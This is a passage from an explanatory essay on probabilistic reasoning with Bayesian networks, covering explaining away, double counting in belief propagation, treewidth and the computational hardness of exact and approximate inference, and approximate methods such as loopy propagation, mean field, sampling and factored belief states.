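P(burglary | both calls) = (0.001 × 0.592) / (0.001 × 0.592 + 0.999 × 0.00149) = 0.284

*Probabilistic Reasoning*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, gets the same figure by adding up the relevant entries of the full table. A burglary makes the calls about 400 times as probable, but burglaries are so rare that even after the calls, there probably wasn't one.

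The alarm also sends a message to earthquake, in which the likelihood of the calls is 0.183 with an earthquake and 0.0017 without one. The homeowner then hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake. The alarm's message to burglary changes, because it no longer averages over whether there was an earthquake. The likelihood of the calls is now 0.599 with a burglary and 0.183 without one, so the probability of a burglary drops to 0.0033.

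| | Before the calls | After both calls | After the calls and the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 0.001 | 0.284 | 0.0033 |
| Earthquake | 0.002 | 0.176 | 1 |
| Alarm | 0.0025 | 0.761 | 0.998 |

### Explaining away

The drop from 0.284 to 0.0033 is an example of explaining away. Independent causes become dependent once the agent observes their common effect, so evidence for one cause lowers the probability of the other. The earthquake accounts for the alarm, so the agent has much less reason to believe there was a burglar. Similarly, evidence for one disease makes a doctor less inclined to suspect another with the same symptoms, even though a patient can have both.

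If the homeowner had heard about the earthquake before either neighbour called, the probability of a burglary would not have changed. This follows from the message rules. With no news from the neighbours, λ for the alarm is 1 whether or not it is ringing, so the alarm's likelihood message to burglary is also 1 for both values, however probable an earthquake is. Learning about one cause changes the probability of the other only when there is some evidence about their common effect. That evidence can be indirect, such as a neighbour's call about an alarm the homeowner hasn't heard.

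An agent can't always store its updated beliefs as separate probabilities. After the calls, the probability of a burglary is 28.4% and that of an earthquake is 17.6%. If the two were still independent, the probability that both had happened would be about 5%. The correct figure is about 0.06%, because either one is enough to account for the calls. The network gives the correct figure because it stores its tables and the evidence, from which the new dependence between the two causes can be calculated.

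Simpler ways of passing influence along links do not always reproduce this pattern. MIT OpenCourseWare's slides describe a network in which active nodes excite their neighbours, with the alarm node linked to both burglary and earthquake. News of an earthquake excites the alarm node, which in turn excites the burglary node. In the correct update, the probability of the alarm rises from 0.761 to 0.998, while burglary becomes much less probable. A designer could add a link through which earthquake suppresses burglary, but every pair of causes would need such a link, which means 45 links for ten causes. A fixed link would also lower the probability of a burglary even when there was no sign of an alarm.

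How far one cause explains away another depends on how the two combine to produce the effect. If every burglary and every earthquake set off the alarm, and nothing else did, learning of the earthquake would bring the probability of a burglary back to 0.001. In the network above, it stays slightly higher because earthquakes set off the alarm only 29% of the time. If an effect requires both causes, there is no explaining away. For example, someone who finds a two-key safe open can conclude that both keyholders were there, and learning that one was there doesn't make the other's presence less probable.

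### Counting evidence once

When Pearl designed the algorithm, he worried that two neighbouring processors exchanging messages might keep raising each other's probabilities forever. For example, rain makes a wet pavement more probable, and a wet pavement makes rain more probable.

This could happen in the pavement example. News of the fall is about 3.9 times as probable if it has rained as if it hasn't, so it should raise the probability of rain from 0.20 to 0.49 and then have no further effect. If the same news went round again and was counted at the rain node as new evidence, the probability would rise to 0.79. After two more rounds it would be 0.98, even though the agent had heard about only one fall.

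Belief propagation prevents this by leaving out of each message whatever came from its recipient. So in the fifth step of the update, when a variable sends a message to a child, it multiplies in the likelihood messages from all the other children. Alternatively, it can start with its full belief and divide out that child's message. The soldiers follow the same rule when they leave the recipient's side out of the count they report. If the leader in the middle of the line told the soldier on the left "five" instead of "three", that soldier would add the two people on the left again and get seven.

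Leaving this step out causes errors even if the messages don't keep circulating. News of the fall should raise the agent's belief that the pavement is wet from 0.30 to 0.81. But if the agent then treats its new belief in rain, 0.49, as independent background information and combines it with the news of the fall, it will put the probability of a wet pavement at 0.92. Pearl warned against the same mistake with Jeffrey's rule, the formula from the Mudrunner example. The rule gives the right answer when all the new evidence about a horse's chances comes through the state of the course, but it goes wrong if the agent's belief about the course already reflects evidence that came from the horse.

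Pearl made this mistake himself in the 1986 murder example. After the laboratory report, the first suspect produces a strong alibi, which is a tenth as probable if he is the killer as if he is not. Pearl multiplies the alibi and the laboratory's message by the probabilities 0.84, 0.085 and 0.076, which already include the laboratory's message, so he counts that message twice. The paper therefore gives the three suspects probabilities of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.26. Starting from the original 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, as Pearl's own rules require, gives 0.34, 0.35 and 0.31, so the first suspect is no longer the most probable killer.

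### Lessons for human reasoners

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, recommends the algorithm in *Learn Bayes Nets!* to people who want to reason better. It suits this purpose because people can understand the intermediate numbers. Darwiche praises Pearl for giving nearly every step a meaning in terms of human thought. For instance, 0.0025 is the probability of an alarm before anyone phones. It is calculated from the chances of burglaries and earthquakes, but it serves as the prior when the calls come in. Demski concludes from this that "prior" and "posterior" are local ideas, which make sense only relative to a particular point in a network of beliefs.

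Demski calls belief propagation a "useful fake model" of thinking. When people learn something, they revise a few beliefs first, and the effects then spread to others, partly through conscious attention. Demski goes further, saying that Bayesian networks more or less describe how people have to think to reason with probabilities in practice. The computation saved by local updating supports this to some extent, but other methods might also be practical.

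Demski also argues that several biases can be seen as confusing the two kinds of message. The main example is base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging how probable it is in a particular case. A homeowner who considers only the likelihoods, 0.592 with a burglary and 0.0015 without, will be more than 99% sure of a burglary, when the right answer is 28%. The homeowner has treated correct likelihoods as probabilities without combining them with the prior.

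This is partly true by definition, since anyone who leaves the prior out of Bayes' rule has only likelihoods left. A more substantial claim would be that people make the error *because* their minds work with likelihoods and mistake them for probabilities, but Demski offers no experiments to support that. People also don't always make the error. Most people who hear a car alarm don't conclude that someone is stealing a car, even though a theft would explain the noise well.

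The comparison with groups may be more useful in practice. Demski suggests that people should avoid double counting information as it passes through a social network. The alarm calculation assumed that John and Mary hadn't spoken to each other. If Mary called only because John had just told her about the alarm, her call adds nothing to his, and the probability of a burglary is 1.6% instead of 28%. The homeowner can't tell which figure is right from the calls alone, and has to ask Mary how she knows. Double counting can also happen when nobody repeats news to the person who told them. If John tells two friends and each phones the homeowner, the same evidence arrives twice.

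## When updating remains hard

Many networks of beliefs contain loops, which means belief propagation may not give exact answers. An agent can still get the exact answer by doing more computation, but for some networks, even ones that take little memory to store, every known method requires too much computation to be practical. This is the most serious objection to the third premise, that an agent can update a compact representation with little computation.

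### The largest table

Suppose rain makes people slip in two ways, by wetting the pavement and by darkening the sky. Arrows run from rain to wet and dark, and from both to slip. To find the probability of a slip, the agent first sums out rain. In the original chain, this left a table for wetness alone. Now it leaves a table with four entries, one for each combination of wet or dry and dark or light. The agent needs the joint table because wet pavements and dark skies tend to occur together, and separate messages about wetness and darkness would lose that information.

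An agent can turn any network with loops into a tree by grouping its variables into clusters, then pass messages between the clusters. Most software for Bayesian networks does this or something similar, according to *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010). The results are exact again, but each cluster needs its own joint table, which doubles in size with each yes-or-no variable added.

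Treewidth measures how large these tables have to be. For a given order of summing out the variables, take the largest table the agent must build, including the variable it is about to sum out, and count the variables in it. The treewidth, *w*, is one less than the smallest count that any order achieves. With *n* variables of *d* values each, the agent sums out each variable once, from a table of at most *d*^(*w*+1) entries, so exact inference takes roughly this many steps:

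*n* × *d*^(*w*+1)

The chain of river levels has a treewidth of 1, so the formula gives 20 × 10², or 2,000 steps, close to the 1,900 multiplications it needed. The burglar alarm has a treewidth of 2 even though it has no loops, because the alarm's table covers three variables.

### A field with a plant disease

In a hypothetical field of 20 rows of 20 plots, a plant disease spreads on a north-westerly wind, so whether a plot is infected depends directly only on the plots immediately to its north and west. The full probability table for all 400 plots has about 10^120 entries, but the network needs only 1,521 probabilities because no plot has more than two parents.

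The farmer finds the disease in the south-east corner and wants to know the probability that the north-west corner is infected too. Neighbouring plots in a row may have caught the disease from the same source further north, so their states are linked. An agent that has summed out the northern rows therefore needs a joint table for the whole next row. The grid has a treewidth of 20, so even with the best order of summing out plots, the largest table has 2^21 entries, or about 2 million, which a laptop can handle easily.

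A field of 100 by 100 plots needs a table with 2^101 entries.

| Network | Numbers to store | Treewidth | Entries in the largest table |
|---|---|---|---|
| River levels over 20 days | 1,719 | 1 | 100 |
| Burglar alarm | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Field of 20 by 20 plots | 1,521 | 20 | about 2 million |
| Field of 100 by 100 plots | 39,601 | 100 | about 2.5 × 10^30 |

Factorising still helps a great deal with the larger field, since the full table would have 2^10,000 entries. But even 2^101 entries are far too many for any agent, although a cheap memory card could hold thousands of copies of the network itself.

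### Logic puzzles as networks

Even a cleverer method than summing out variables, one that avoided the large tables, would probably be slow on some networks. In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in arbitrary Bayesian networks is NP-hard, meaning that a quick method for it would give a quick method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A method is quick in this sense if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a quick method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

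The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. In the puzzle, known as 3-SAT, someone has to decide whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. A course page from the University of Illinois gives this example:

(X or Y or Z) and (X or not Y or not Z) and (X or W or Y)

To build the network, the agent makes each of the four variables a fair coin with no parents. It then adds one node for each bracket, whose table makes it true exactly when the bracket is true. Finally, it joins the bracket nodes two at a time with "and" nodes, the last of which is true exactly when the whole formula is. Of the 16 ways the coins can land, 11 satisfy the formula, so the last node is true with probability 11/16. If no combination satisfied the formula, this probability would be zero. An agent that could always compute it could solve every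 such puzzle.

The network stays small as the puzzle grows. The network for a formula with 100 variables and 400 brackets needs fewer than 5,000 numbers, but the coins can land in about 10^30 ways.

The probability also gives the number of solutions, which can be harder to find than whether any exist. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, showed that counting solutions is intractable even for some formulas that are easy to satisfy. Some of these contain no "not", so setting every variable to true always works. Others consist of rules such as "if A and B, then C". A computer can check whether a set of these rules is consistent in time proportional to its length, but counting the cases that satisfy it is intractable. Even estimating the count is intractable for most of the restricted kinds of formula Roth studied. So reasoning can become hard when beliefs come in degrees,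 even if it is easy when they are certain.

### Approximate answers

Few agents need exact probabilities. *Probabilistic Inference and Accuracy Guarantees*, a set of slides from MIRI, an AI risk research institute, points out that getting 0.546781 instead of 0.546780 may be fine, but getting 0.01 instead of 0.96 usually is not. An agent might therefore accept any answer guaranteed to be within a set distance of the right one.

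Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference in Bayesian networks is also NP-hard, for any guaranteed error below 0.5. An agent can guarantee an error of at most 0.5 by always answering 0.5, so the theorem covers every guarantee better than that. Kwisthout (2016) explains in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that the result holds even if the agent has observed only one variable and no variable has more than three parents.

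The puzzle network shows why. Suppose an agent had a quick method for estimating probabilities, with an error always below 0.5. The agent assumes the formula is true and estimates the probability that X is true. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the real probability can't be zero, so some solution has X true, and the agent sets X to true. If the estimate is below 0.5, the real probability can't be 1, so some solution has X false, and the agent sets X to false. Keeping that value fixed, it does the same for each remaining variable in turn, then checks whether these values satisfy the formula, which they will if any solution exists.

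Updating can remain hard because the agent has to account for evidence. An agent that has observed nothing can estimate the probability of any variable by simulating the network from the top down and counting how often the variable comes out true. About 10,000 simulations are enough to get within 0.01 of the right answer 95% of the time, however large the network is. Once it has evidence, the agent could discard every simulation that doesn't match its observations. But both neighbours phone in only about one in 480 simulations of the alarm network, and the matching fraction shrinks as observations accumulate. A compact network therefore always lets an agent make rough forecasts with little computation, but it doesn't always let the agent learn from evidence as easily, which is the ability factorised cognition is meant to explain.

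### Whether low treewidth is necessary

The theorems of Cooper and of Dagum and Luby show that some networks are hard, but not which ones. Kwisthout and colleagues tried to show that treewidth separates the hard networks from the easy ones. They relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. This is a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. If it is true, no algorithm that accepts every network can do much better than existing methods on those with large treewidth. More exactly, its running time can't be the size of the network raised to a power that grows more slowly than *w*/log *w*, where *w* is the treewidth, even if multiplied by a factor that depends only on the graph.

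That hypothesis is now in serious doubt. Twyman reports in *Another AI Breakthrough* that an AI model has produced an algorithm for 3-SAT that would be far faster than the hypothesis allows, and that the proof checker Lean has checked the result step by step. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis in 1999, are leading a review. If the result stands, the 2010 theorem, which assumes the hypothesis, no longer gives a reason to think that large treewidth makes inference slow.

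Other arguments for a similar boundary don't rely on the hypothesis. Exact inference can count a formula's solutions, and a quick way to tell whether any exist doesn't automatically give a quick way to count them. *Can You Link Up With Treewidth?* (2024) uses a separate, weaker hypothesis about counting as one basis for its lower bounds. *k-SUM Hardness Implies Treewidth-SETH* (2025) derives treewidth limits for several graph problems from a conjecture about picking *k* numbers with a given sum. The theorems of Cooper and of Dagum and Luby don't depend on the hypothesis either, because they assume only P ≠ NP.

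One limit on quick updating doesn't depend on an unproved assumption. On 23 November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs of a 1979 conjecture called VP ≠ VNP, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The proofs imply that no reasonably short sequence of arithmetic operations can compute the permanent of a large matrix. If the matrix gives each worker's score at each job, you get the permanent by multiplying the scores in each complete assignment of workers to jobs, then adding up the products. A Bayesian network with small tables can encode this sum. So methods that only do arithmetic on the table entries in an order fixed by the graph, such as variable elimination and message passing, can't be quick on every network. A method that used the particular numbers in the tables could still be quick, and the proofs don't settle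 whether P = NP.

Even finding the treewidth of a network is difficult. Bonnet (2024) proved in *Treewidth Inapproximability and Tight ETH Lower Bound* that it is NP-hard to compute it to within a factor of 1.00005. In practice, programs use rules of thumb to choose an order for summing out the variables, and can miss a much faster one.

### The appeal to approximation

Many psychologists model perception, language and reasoning as Bayesian inference. They generally accept that the exact calculations would be too much for a brain, but say that people approximate them. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) argued in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that this answer isn't enough.

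One example is finding the most probable explanation, the combination of answers to several questions that best fits the evidence. A doctor might want to know which combination of thirty possible diseases a patient most probably has, not just the probability of each one. Shimony (1994), in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard*, showed that this problem is NP-hard even when the size of the network grows only in proportion to the number of variables. In general, it is also NP-hard to find a combination whose probability is close to the highest, or one whose probability is at least some chosen figure, whether 0.9 or 0.001.

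This seems to conflict with the experience of researchers whose approximate programs run fast and perform well. Kwisthout and colleagues explain that these programs do well only on some kinds of input, while the psychological theory is meant to cover all of them. The theorist therefore has to say which inputs the mind deals with. If they all have low treewidth, for example, the problem becomes tractable, but the exact answer can then be computed efficiently too. In that case, restricting the inputs makes the theory feasible, and approximation is not essential.

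This is a good argument against anyone who assumes that an approximate method is therefore tractable, but a weaker one against a theorist who never claimed accuracy on every input. Millgram points out that "approximation" is a flexible notion. A method might count as a good approximation because it is right most of the time, or right in the cases that tend to come up, and the theorems don't rule out either. But to defend a method on these grounds, the theorist has to know which cases tend to come up, which is the information Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij asked for.

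If a method is sometimes badly wrong, it is also unclear why it counts as an approximation to Bayesian inference rather than a different rule that agrees with it in easy cases. In *Approximating Bayes?*, Levy (2025) considers three interpretations of the claim that the mind approximates one calculation by carrying out another, and finds problems with all of them.

### How often hard cases arise

A theorem about the worst case doesn't show that typical cases are hard. Ordinary beliefs about groceries and newspapers don't much resemble logic puzzles with 400 conditions, and Millgram argues that reasonable assumptions often make large classes of interesting cases easy.

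But some real problems are as hard as the theorems suggest. A cipher scrambles a message in many simple steps, so a network of small tables can describe exactly how the message and the key produce the scrambled text. Working out the key from a message and its scrambled version then means updating that network on both. Good ciphers are designed to make this infeasible, even for someone who knows every table. People can't do it either, so this doesn't count against the modelling claim. But the efficiency claim can cover only a limited class of problems, and its defenders need to specify that class.

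Dagum and Luby (1997) showed in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* that their earlier theorem depends on extreme probabilities, such as the certainties that fill the tables in a cipher or a logic puzzle. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that approximation is feasible when the probability of each value of a variable doesn't vary too much with the values of the variable's parents. Huggins measures this variation by dividing the value's highest probability across all combinations of the parents' values by its lowest, and the largest such ratio in the network mustn't be too big. In the alarm network it is 950, because the alarm rings with probability 0.95 in one case and 0.001 in another. For a logical "and" it is infinite, because the lowest probability is zero, and Huggins concludes that determinism is the main obstacle to approximation.

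This helps an agent in a noisy world, but only if it has made few observations. Kwisthout notes that with unlimited evidence the problem is NP-hard for any ratio above 1. Weak evidence adds up, so many noisy observations can have the same effect as a certain one. If a witness's report is only twice as likely when it is true as when it is false, twenty independent reports of the same event multiply the odds by about a million. Real agents make observations all the time, so noise alone won't make updating tractable for them. It also doesn't help them find the most probable explanation. Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi showed in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities* that finding or approximating this explanation remains NP-hard even when no probability is extreme.

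### Structure that the graph doesn't show

Treewidth depends only on which variables are linked, so it can make a problem look harder than it is. Suppose that what appears on a television depends on the chosen channel and on what each of 30 channels is broadcasting. The screen has 31 parents, so the network has a treewidth of at least 31. But once the agent knows which channel is on, the other 29 don't affect the screen. This is called context-specific independence, meaning that two variables are independent given one value of a third but not given another. The agent can split the problem into 30 easy cases, one for each possible channel.

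Similarly, whether a motion passes in a committee of 100 depends on all 100 votes, but only the number in favour matters. If the members vote independently, an agent can go through them one by one and keep a running count, which can take at most 101 values.

Sometimes this kind of structure removes only part of the difficulty. In a model where many independent diseases cause symptoms through noisy-OR tables, an absent symptom means that all the patient's diseases failed to cause it, so the calculation splits into a separate factor for each disease. The probability that a symptom is present is 1 minus such a product, so each present symptom doubles the number of products to calculate. Ten present symptoms require 1,024 products, even with hundreds of diseases, while forty present symptoms would require about a trillion.

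Probabilistic circuits store beliefs in a way that uses such structure. A circuit builds the joint distribution from nested sums and products. The parts of each product share no variables, and the parts of each sum all involve the same variables. Because of these two rules, the agent can find the probability of any set of observations in one pass through the circuit, in time proportional to the circuit's size, even if the corresponding graph has a high treewidth.

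An agent that stores its beliefs in a small circuit can therefore always update individual beliefs with little computation. But some small networks, including the one that encodes the permanent, have no small circuit. This moves the difficulty from the third premise to the second, which must now be that the world is simple enough for a small circuit, not just a small network.

### Which problems the claim covers

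A defender of the efficiency claim has to describe how causes connect, as well as point out that most things have few direct causes. The second point is not enough alone, because it is as true of the variables in the 100-by-100 field as of those in the burglar alarm example. The defender could show, for instance, that a few variables are enough to separate one part of the agent's beliefs from the rest. Simon's insulated rooms suggest that the world often has this structure, but a room's average temperature is a coarse summary, and leaving out the details makes the update approximate.

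An agent could also keep its treewidth low by ignoring some links. *Exact and Approximate Algorithms for Polytree Learning* (2026) recommends more work on learning networks whose treewidth stays below a fixed limit, so that inference remains efficient. If the farmer treated each row of the field as a separate chain, updating would be trivial, but finding disease in one row would never lead the farmer to suspect it in the next. How much this matters depends on what the farmer has to decide. Ignoring the links between rows would do no harm if the farmer only had to choose whether to spray the whole field, but it would make the source of the disease harder to trace.

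The difficulty also depends on the question. Judging how probable one disease is can be much easier than finding the most probable combination of diseases. According to Kwisthout (2015), an agent can find the most probable combination efficiently if the treewidth is small, each variable has few values, and that combination has a high probability.

Researchers can test the last of these conditions on people. Someone watching a friend take out flour, eggs and sugar quickly concludes that the friend is baking a cake. If the friend were also packing a lunch and clearing out the cupboard, several combinations of goals might explain the friend's actions about equally well. An observer who relies on one explanation standing out should then become slower or make more mistakes.

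## Approximate updates and updates that stop early

The farmer with 100 by 100 plots will never get the exact probability of disease in every plot, but rough estimates may be enough to decide where to spray. A bounded agent can use such approximations. It can also respond to new evidence by revising only the few beliefs that matter for what it is doing. Both methods risk some accuracy, and the loss ranges from negligible to disastrous.

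### Running the tree algorithm on a network with loops

Loopy belief propagation is ordinary belief propagation applied to a network that has loops. Each node starts by sending messages that carry no information. In every later round, it computes new messages from the ones its neighbours sent in the previous round. The agent stops once the beliefs barely change between rounds.

In the version of the pavement example where rain also darkens the sky, the sky is dark on 80% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. The probability of a slip is 0.30 when it is wet and dark, 0.10 when it is only wet, 0.02 when it is only dark and 0.01 otherwise. Loopy propagation treats the messages about wetness and darkness as independent, so it puts the probability of a slip at 0.053 instead of 0.069. When the agent then hears that someone has slipped, the messages settle within a few rounds and give rain a probability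 of 0.690, compared with the exact figure of 0.683.

The method does not always work this well. Murphy, Weiss and Jordan (1999), in *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference*, compared it with exact inference on four networks with many loops. On three, the messages always settled and the beliefs were close to the exact ones. These were a layered network of a kind common in image analysis (10 rounds on average), a small invented network of diseases and symptoms (9 rounds), and ALARM, which medical experts built for monitoring patients in intensive care (15 rounds). The fourth, QMR-DT, is a real diagnostic network with about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings. In all four patient cases they tried on it, nearly every probability kept jumping back and forth between two quite different values.

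The oscillation was partly due to the rarity of the diseases. A typical disease in QMR-DT has a prior probability of about one in a thousand. When Murphy and colleagues replaced these priors with random numbers between 0 and 1, all four cases settled and agreed well with the exact answers. When they made the diseases rare in the small invented network, it began to oscillate too. They suspected that the underlying cause was unusual evidence, since a patient with many symptoms is improbable if every disease is rare. But the layered network still settled when they gave it unusual evidence. They also tried averaging the two values, which gave poor answers, and blending each new message with the previous one, which made oscillation rarer but sometimes led to beliefs that were quite wrong.

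Murphy and colleagues point out that an agent can tell within a few rounds whether the messages are settling, and so whether the method suits the problem. This check is useful, but most diseases are rare, so loopy propagation failed on the more realistic of the two diagnostic networks.

Researchers have since found ways to improve accuracy. Yang, Wang and Lan (2026), in *Extended Neighborhood Message Passing for Inference in Loopy Factor Graphs*, group each variable with the nodes on short loops around it and do the calculation for the whole group jointly. One setting controls the maximum length of a loop that counts as short. If the groups capture all the dependence that the loops create, the answers are exact. In tests on models of electrical power grids, larger groups generally gave better answers, and exact ones on several grids, but they also needed larger joint calculations.

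Midha and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond Belief Propagation*, instead add correction terms for the loops. They prove that the error shrinks exponentially as they add more terms, provided that longer loops contribute much less than shorter ones. They tested this on the Ising model, a grid of two-valued variables, each of which tends to agree with its neighbours. Plain belief propagation was accurate when this tendency was weak or strong, but less accurate near the critical point in between, where even distant variables fluctuate together.

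### Mean field and sampling

A mean-field approximation ignores dependence more thoroughly. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. Give every variable its own probability, and treat all the variables as independent.
2. Pick one variable and choose the probability for it that best fits the network, given the current probabilities of its neighbours.
3. Do the same for the other variables, and keep going round until nothing changes.

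No mean-field step makes the overall fit worse, so the process doesn't oscillate as loopy propagation can. But it can make the agent badly overconfident. Suppose Ann and Ben come together to 49% of parties, both miss another 49%, and each comes alone to 1%. The right probability for each is 0.5. If the agent's current probability for Ben is *b*, the natural logarithm of the best-fitting odds for Ann is (2*b* − 1) × ln 49. An agent that starts with *b* = 0.6 gives Ann 0.69, which raises Ben to 0.81, and further updates raise both to 0.98. Mean field lacks the safeguard against this kind of feedback that Pearl built into belief propagation.

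The simplest kind of sampling throws away every simulated run that doesn't match the observations. Likelihood weighting wastes fewer runs. The agent fixes the observed variables at their observed values, simulates the rest from the top down, and weights each run by how probable the observations are in it.

This still works poorly when the evidence points to something rare. After both neighbours have called about the burglar alarm, a run in which the alarm rings gets a weight of 0.63 and any other run gets 0.0005. But the alarm rings in only about one run in 400. With 200 runs, there is a 60% chance that it never rings, in which case the agent will almost always put the probability of a burglary at zero instead of 28%. Murphy and colleagues used likelihood weighting for comparison, and on ALARM its estimates matched the exact answers only weakly with 200 runs but considerably better with 1,000.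 An agent can always make sampling more accurate by adding runs, although halving the typical error takes four times as many. Further rounds of loopy propagation or mean field don't help once the beliefs have settled.

### Cutting the links after every step

An agent's exact beliefs about a changing world can also become very large, even when the network that describes that world is small. Suppose an agent monitors motorway traffic and keeps a belief state, which is its probability distribution over the hidden state of the world given everything observed so far. Each car reacts to only a few others, so the network is small. But a car that brakes affects the car behind it, which affects the next, and before long no two cars are independent. The exact belief state is then a single enormous table covering all the cars together. *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and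 Koller, 1998) gives an example in which every variable depends on every other by the third time step, although each has few direct links.

Boyen and Koller's solution is to cut the links after every step:

1. Use the current belief state to predict the next state of the world.
2. Update the prediction on the new observations.
3. Work out the probabilities for each part of the world separately, and discard the dependence between parts.

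The agent starts the next step from the product of the separate distributions, which is called a factored belief state. Each part keeps the probabilities it had after the update, but the agent forgets how the parts depend on each other. In the alarm example, it would forget that a burglary and an earthquake are rival explanations of the calls. If it learned of an earthquake at the next step, it would leave the probability of a burglary at 28.4% instead of lowering it to 0.33%.

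If such errors piled up, the belief state would soon be worthless. Boyen and Koller proved that in a sufficiently random world they don't. They measure error by relative entropy, which compares the exact probability P(s) of each state with the approximate probability Q(s):

D = sum over s of P(s) × ln(P(s) / Q(s))

This is zero when the two agree. Someone who thinks a fair coin lands heads 52% of the time has an error of 0.0008.

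The proof depends on how fast the world "mixes", meaning how quickly the influence of its past fades. Suppose each day is either sunny or rainy, and has the same weather as the day before with probability 0.9. A forecaster who is sure that today is sunny gives tomorrow a 0.9 chance of sun and a 0.1 chance of rain, while one who is sure that today is rainy gives a 0.1 chance of sun and a 0.9 chance of rain. Their forecasts overlap by 0.2, which is the smaller of their two chances of sun (0.1) plus the smaller of their two chances of rain (0.1). The mixing rate γ is the smallest such overlap for any two starting states.

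Boyen and Koller showed that each step multiplies the error by at most 1 − γ, and that observations don't increase it on average. If cutting the links adds at most ε each time, the expected error is never more than:

ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + … = ε/γ

With the weather's mixing rate of 0.2, the expected error stays below 5ε however long the agent runs.

A world with many parts could still mix very slowly. Take 20 switches that each flip with probability 0.05 at every step. A single switch has a mixing rate of 0.1, but the rate for all 20 together is at most about one in ten million, because two worlds with every switch in opposite positions hardly ever reach the same state. But if the agent's belief state treats the switches as independent, its errors shrink at the rate for a single switch, even if the exact belief state has many dependencies between them. So cutting the links causes errors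 but also helps limit them. When the parts influence each other, the guaranteed rate falls to (γ/*r*)^*q*, where each part depends on at most *r* parts and influences at most *q*.

Boyen and Koller tested the method on a network for monitoring motorway traffic. It has ten variables that the agent must carry from one step to the next, in two weakly linked groups of five. Treating the groups as separate cut the time per step from 1.72 seconds to 0.11. Over 1,000 steps, the error averaged 0.0007 and never exceeded 0.065. On a network for a water purification plant, the method was 31 times as fast as exact inference, with an average error of 0.006 over 3,000 steps. They also divided the traffic variables in other ways:

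| Groups of variables | Speed-up | Average error | Fair coin with the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 5, following the weak links | 15 times | 0.0006 | 52% heads |
| 3 + 2 + 4 + 1, splitting those groups further | 20 times | 0.015 | 59% heads |
| 3 + 3 + 4, ignoring the links | 20 times | 0.13 | 74% heads |

The last two divisions are equally fast, but the one made without regard to the structure of the traffic has almost nine times the error. An agent therefore has to know which parts of its world interact only weakly, as the parts of Simon's nearly decomposable systems do.

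The experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorem is. For the division into two groups of five, the guaranteed mixing rate is only 4 × 10^−8, so the theorem allows the error to grow to 25 million times ε, but the actual errors were tiny. The theorem also gives no bound on errors about facts that don't change. The identity of the killer in Pearl's murder trial has a mixing rate of zero, so a mistake about it doesn't fade with time, and only further evidence can correct it.

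### A bird and the price of petrol

All these methods still revise every belief, if only roughly. In April 2024, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described an agent that leaves most of its beliefs unchanged. Most observations are irrelevant to most of what an agent believes. For example, someone who sees a bird fly past the window learns nothing about the price of petrol. Wentworth therefore expects that messages starting from an observation will usually fade after a few links, and that the agent can ignore the rest of its model.

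Choices can be local in the same way. A person comparing two lunches by expected utility needs to consider only the few things that the choice of lunch affects. Everything else they care about, including their children's careers and the fate of the rainforest, adds the same amount to the expected utility of each lunch, so it cancels out in the comparison.

The cancellation requires the person's values, as well as their beliefs, to split into separate parts. How much a £10 saving matters depends on how much money they have, so they can't ignore their bank balance just because it will be about the same after either lunch. But they can treat it as a fixed figure, which is still much less work than recalculating everything.

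Wentworth presents this as a picture of how such agents might work, and says that the exact form of the message-passing algorithm for a big, complex model is an open problem. One difficulty is that the agent can't always tell in advance which beliefs an observation will affect. A bird covered in oil may mean that a tanker has sunk, which does bear on the price of petrol. The agent has to start passing messages to find out how far they need to go.

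For trees, exact methods already avoid most of the work of updating. Ordinary belief propagation visits every variable after each new piece of evidence so that all the answers are ready in advance. *Logarithmic-Time Updates and Queries in Probabilistic Networks* describes a method that changes only a few stored summaries and works out an answer when someone asks for it, which postpones work the agent may never need. The number of steps for an update or a query grows with the logarithm of the number of variables, so going from a thousand variables to a million only about doubles the work. *Adaptive Inference on General Graphical Models*, by Acar, Ihler and colleagues, extends fast, exact updates to networks with loops and to changes in the links themselves.

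An agent that wants to revise all its beliefs can still choose the order in which it does so. In *Residual Belief Propagation*, Elidan, McGraw and Koller schedule the messages in a loopy network to reduce a bound on how far the beliefs are from settling. They designed this schedule to reach stable beliefs faster, and in more cases, than a fixed order does.

### How far news travels

Influence fades along a chain of noisy links, but in a network with many branches, news can arrive by many routes, and together they may make up for what each one loses. *Learning Loosely Connected Markov Random Fields (2012)* gives a condition for the Ising model that takes both into account. If each variable has at most *d* neighbours and the strongest link has strength *J*, influence decays exponentially with distance whenever:

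(*d* − 1) × tanh *J* < 1

On its own, a link of strength *J* lets one variable change the probability of its neighbour by tanh *J*. If each variable has at most *d* neighbours, the change can spread from there to at most *d* − 1 others. The total effect shrinks at each step as long as (*d* − 1) tanh *J* is below 1. On a square grid, where each variable has four neighbours, this holds when tanh *J* is below 1/3.

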